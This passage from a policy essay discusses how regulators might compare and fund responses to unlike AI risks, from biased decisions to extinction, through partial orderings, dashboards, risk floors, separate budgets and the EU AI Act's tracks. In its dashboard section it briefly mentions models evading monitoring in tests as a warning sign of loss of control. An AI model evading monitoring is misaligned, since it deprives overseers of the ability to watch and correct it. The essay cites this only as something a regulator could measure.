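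These assessments show that governments can compare many unlike disasters, but they are poor guides to extinction because they are tools for emergency planning. The British and Swiss methods leave out the most extreme version of each hazard, which keeps extinction from dominating the comparison. The Swiss office explains that extreme, rare events could strongly influence priorities without helping anyone to plan. The top Dutch class for deaths starts at 10,000, so extinction would get the same rating on that criterion as a flood that killed that many people.

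Leaving out scenarios can be harmful. The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in 2024, criticised the government for relying too heavily on one scenario, a flu pandemic. An AI risk register that used a chatbot outage to represent all AI accidents could lead to the same mistake.

### Partial ordering

The Dutch analysts plot impact against likelihood but don't multiply them. They look separately at the most likely threats, the most severe ones and those that are high in both likelihood and impact, and leave the choice between these perspectives to policymakers.

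The plot still ranks many pairs of risks. A pandemic like Covid and a coastal flood are both "catastrophic", but the pandemic is "somewhat likely" and the flood is "unlikely". The pandemic is therefore the greater risk under any formula that gives some weight to both impact and likelihood. The plot doesn't rank wildfires against a pandemic, because wildfires are likelier but less severe.

Amartya Sen has long argued that an incomplete ranking, or partial ordering, can be enough to act on. He suggests considering every set of weights that seems reasonable and keeping the comparisons that come out the same under all of them.

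Suppose a regulator scores three policies on how much each would reduce four kinds of AI risk, and all three cost the same:

| Policy | Bias | Misuse | Accidents | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

P is at least as good as Q on every kind of harm, and better on bias and accidents. The regulator can reject Q without choosing any weights. P and R are harder to compare because P is better on three kinds of harm and R is better on catastrophe. If the weights on bias, misuse, accidents and catastrophe are b, m, a and c, and they add up to 1, then:

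P's score − R's score = 2b + m + a − 2c = 1 + b − 3c

P beats R if c, the weight on catastrophe, is less than (1 + b) ÷ 3, where b is the weight on bias. With equal weights of 0.25, the limit for c is about 0.42, so P wins. It also wins whenever c is below one-third, whatever the value of b, so a campaigner who sets c at 0.1 and a safety researcher who sets it at 0.3 can both support P. R wins whenever c is above one-half. People need to discuss b only if c lies between one-third and one-half.

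P beats Q even if the scores show only order, but the comparison between P and R assumes that a point on catastrophe is the same size as a point on bias before anyone applies weights. If R's extra two points stood for a large fall in the chance of extinction, many people would think the scoring had made the result unfair before any weights were applied.

One policy is also less likely to beat another on every criterion as the number of criteria grows. If the scores of two policies were unrelated and never tied, one would beat the other on all four criteria 1 time in 8, and on all 18 Dutch criteria 1 time in 131,072. Real scores are usually related, so clear wins are more common than this, but a regulator who wants a useful partial ordering should keep the list short.

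Related scores can also make a ranking look better supported than it is. MIT plots the Delphi study's 24 AI risks by expected severity and by the likelihood of significant harm. Both figures come from the same experts' forecasts, and a higher chance of severe harm raises both. If one risk is higher than another on both axes, that supports the ranking less than agreement between two independent measures would.

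### Dashboards

A regulator that can't rank two risks can still publish the facts about each, for example in a dashboard that shows several measures side by side without combining them. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) gave examples of a similar format, the "risk profile", for dissimilar risks.

The best-known argument for dashboards comes from a commission on measuring economic performance and social progress, which the French president Nicolas Sarkozy set up in 2008. In their 2009 report, the economists who led it, Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, described a car with a meter that added the current speed to the remaining fuel. The sum would be useless to a driver, who needs to know each number separately.

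The commission still wanted to keep a monetary index for the economic side of sustainability, alongside physical indicators of how close the world was to dangerous environmental damage. An AI dashboard could likewise report fraud in dollars and wrongful detentions as a count, and track warning signs of loss of control, such as how often models evade monitoring in tests. Readers could see an increase in evasion even if nobody could convert it into a probability of extinction.

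However, the commission acknowledged that large dashboards lack the appeal of a single headline figure and often don't show which measures matter most. Readers then choose for themselves, as journalists did when they picked out existential safety from the AI Safety Index. A minister who sees that fraud has fallen by $1 billion and evasion has doubled still has to decide where to spend the next million pounds.

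### Floors

A floor is a minimum standard that no gain elsewhere can offset. Mantelero's separate index for each right has a similar purpose. In the three-policy example, a floor of 2 on bias would rule out R, however much R did to prevent catastrophe. A floor of 2 on catastrophe would rule out P and Q, so a regulator who set both floors would have to reject all three. Floors therefore work best when there are enough options that at least one meets every floor.

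The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial dangers in Britain, combines a limit on risk with a weighing of costs against benefits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it treats an industrial risk to a member of the public as unacceptable if it exceeds about a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year, almost whatever the benefits. Below that limit, companies must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the gain.

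If a 10% chance of human extinction by 2100 is spread evenly over 74 years, each person's risk is about 1 in 700 per year, roughly 14 times this limit. A 0.1% chance works out to about 1 in 74,000 per year, which is well within the limit even though it amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths. The limit concerns the risk to each individual, which is why the Executive has a separate one for accidents that could kill 50 or more people. An AI regulator would similarly need a limit for disasters that could kill many people, as well as one for each person's risk.

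Officials also have to choose where to set each floor. A floor of zero risk would forbid almost every use of AI. Any other floor reflects a judgement about how much risk people should accept for the benefits, so officials weigh risks against benefits once, when they set the floor, instead of in every case.

### Separate budgets

An agency can also give each kind of harm its own budget. Holden Karnofsky defended a version of this idea in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), when he led the American funder Open Philanthropy. The funder would set aside money for several views about what matters most, such as helping people alive today or protecting the long-term future, even if calculations based on one view implied that all the money should go to that view's priorities.

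Comparisons are much easier when each kind of AI risk has its own budget. Officials with a budget for reducing biased decisions can compare audits by how many wrongful detentions each one prevents. Officials with a budget for reducing extinction risk can compare research projects by the share of the risk each one removes. If one project removes a millionth of the risk and another removes two millionths for the same money, the second is better whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 10%. The disputed probability multiplies the benefit of both projects equally, so it cancels out. It would not cancel out if one project reduced a different danger, such as permanent dictatorship.

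This arrangement also protects work on present harms, because an alarming new forecast of extinction would not take money from the audits. But the money would stay where it was even if the forecast were well founded and the money ought to move.

### The AI Act's separate tracks

The EU's AI Act combines floors with separate sets of rules:

| Track | Example | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
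| Prohibited practices | Harmful forms of social scoring | Nobody may use them | €35 million or 7% of annual turnover |
| High-risk uses | Software for hiring or credit scoring | Manage risks, use suitable data and allow human oversight | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The most capable models | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% |

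For large companies, the higher of the two amounts applies. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the third track if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it.

Officials can apply these rules without deciding how many biased hiring decisions are as bad as a biological attack. If a company builds hiring software on a very capable model, the company has the second track's duties and the model's developer has the third's. National authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk uses, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models, so the tracks also have partly separate staff and budgets.

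The tracks don't neatly match kinds of harm. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights as well as on safety. Software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime can fall into either of the first two tracks. The Act bans it if it relies solely on profiling or personality traits, but a program like COMPAS that also used relevant facts about past crimes would probably count as high-risk.

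The fines aren't a scale of harm either. The last two tracks share a maximum fine, but that doesn't mean legislators thought them equally bad, as with the two thresholds in California's SB 53.

Even the prohibitions involve some weighing. The Act generally bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, but makes exceptions for purposes such as finding kidnap victims and preventing an imminent terrorist attack. Legislators must have weighed privacy against lives when they wrote these exceptions, but they did so for a few specific situations and did not need a rate that would apply to every loss of privacy.

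### How weights return when money moves

The main objection to all these methods is that anyone who has to split money between risks must still weigh them against each other. If a legislature gives £60 million to audits and £40 million to safety research, supporters of a single scale can ask why it didn't give another million to either one.

Suppose the last £1 million spent on audits prevents 100 wrongful detentions, and the last £1 million spent on research removes one ten-millionth of the risk of extinction:

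| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths the research prevents | Detentions per death at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 | About 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.82 | About 122 |

The legislature can judge this split with only a rough exchange rate. Suppose its members agree only that a death is between 50 and 5,000 times as bad as a wrongful detention. If the chance of extinction is 0.1%, the split implies a rate of 122, which is within their range, so they have no clear reason to move money. If the chance is 10%, the implied rate is 1.2, far below the range, so they should move money to research. As they do, the best research projects will run out and the audits they give up will become more valuable, which will raise the implied rate. They can stop when it is back within the range.

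So the objection is right that weights are still needed, but they can be given as a range for one pair of harms. The legislature still doesn't need a total for all AI harm, or a price for every loss of privacy. However, if several offices choose freely within the range, their choices can waste money, a problem Herlitz calls value leakage. The offices could agree on one rate within the range for routine decisions, but then they would have a small common scale for those two harms.

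Partial ordering, floors and separate budgets all reduce the number of decisions that depend on the disputed chance of extinction, but the decision about how to divide resources between present harms and extinction risk still depends on it.

The Swiss office calls the response to specific risks "a political decision", and ANV likewise leaves the choice of priorities to others. That is reasonable because voters can remove legislators who divide the money badly, but not a panel that designs an index. Legislators may still give most of the money to the risk that was most recently in the news. Publishing the range of exchange rates and the estimated effect of the last million pounds in each budget would make this easier to spot.
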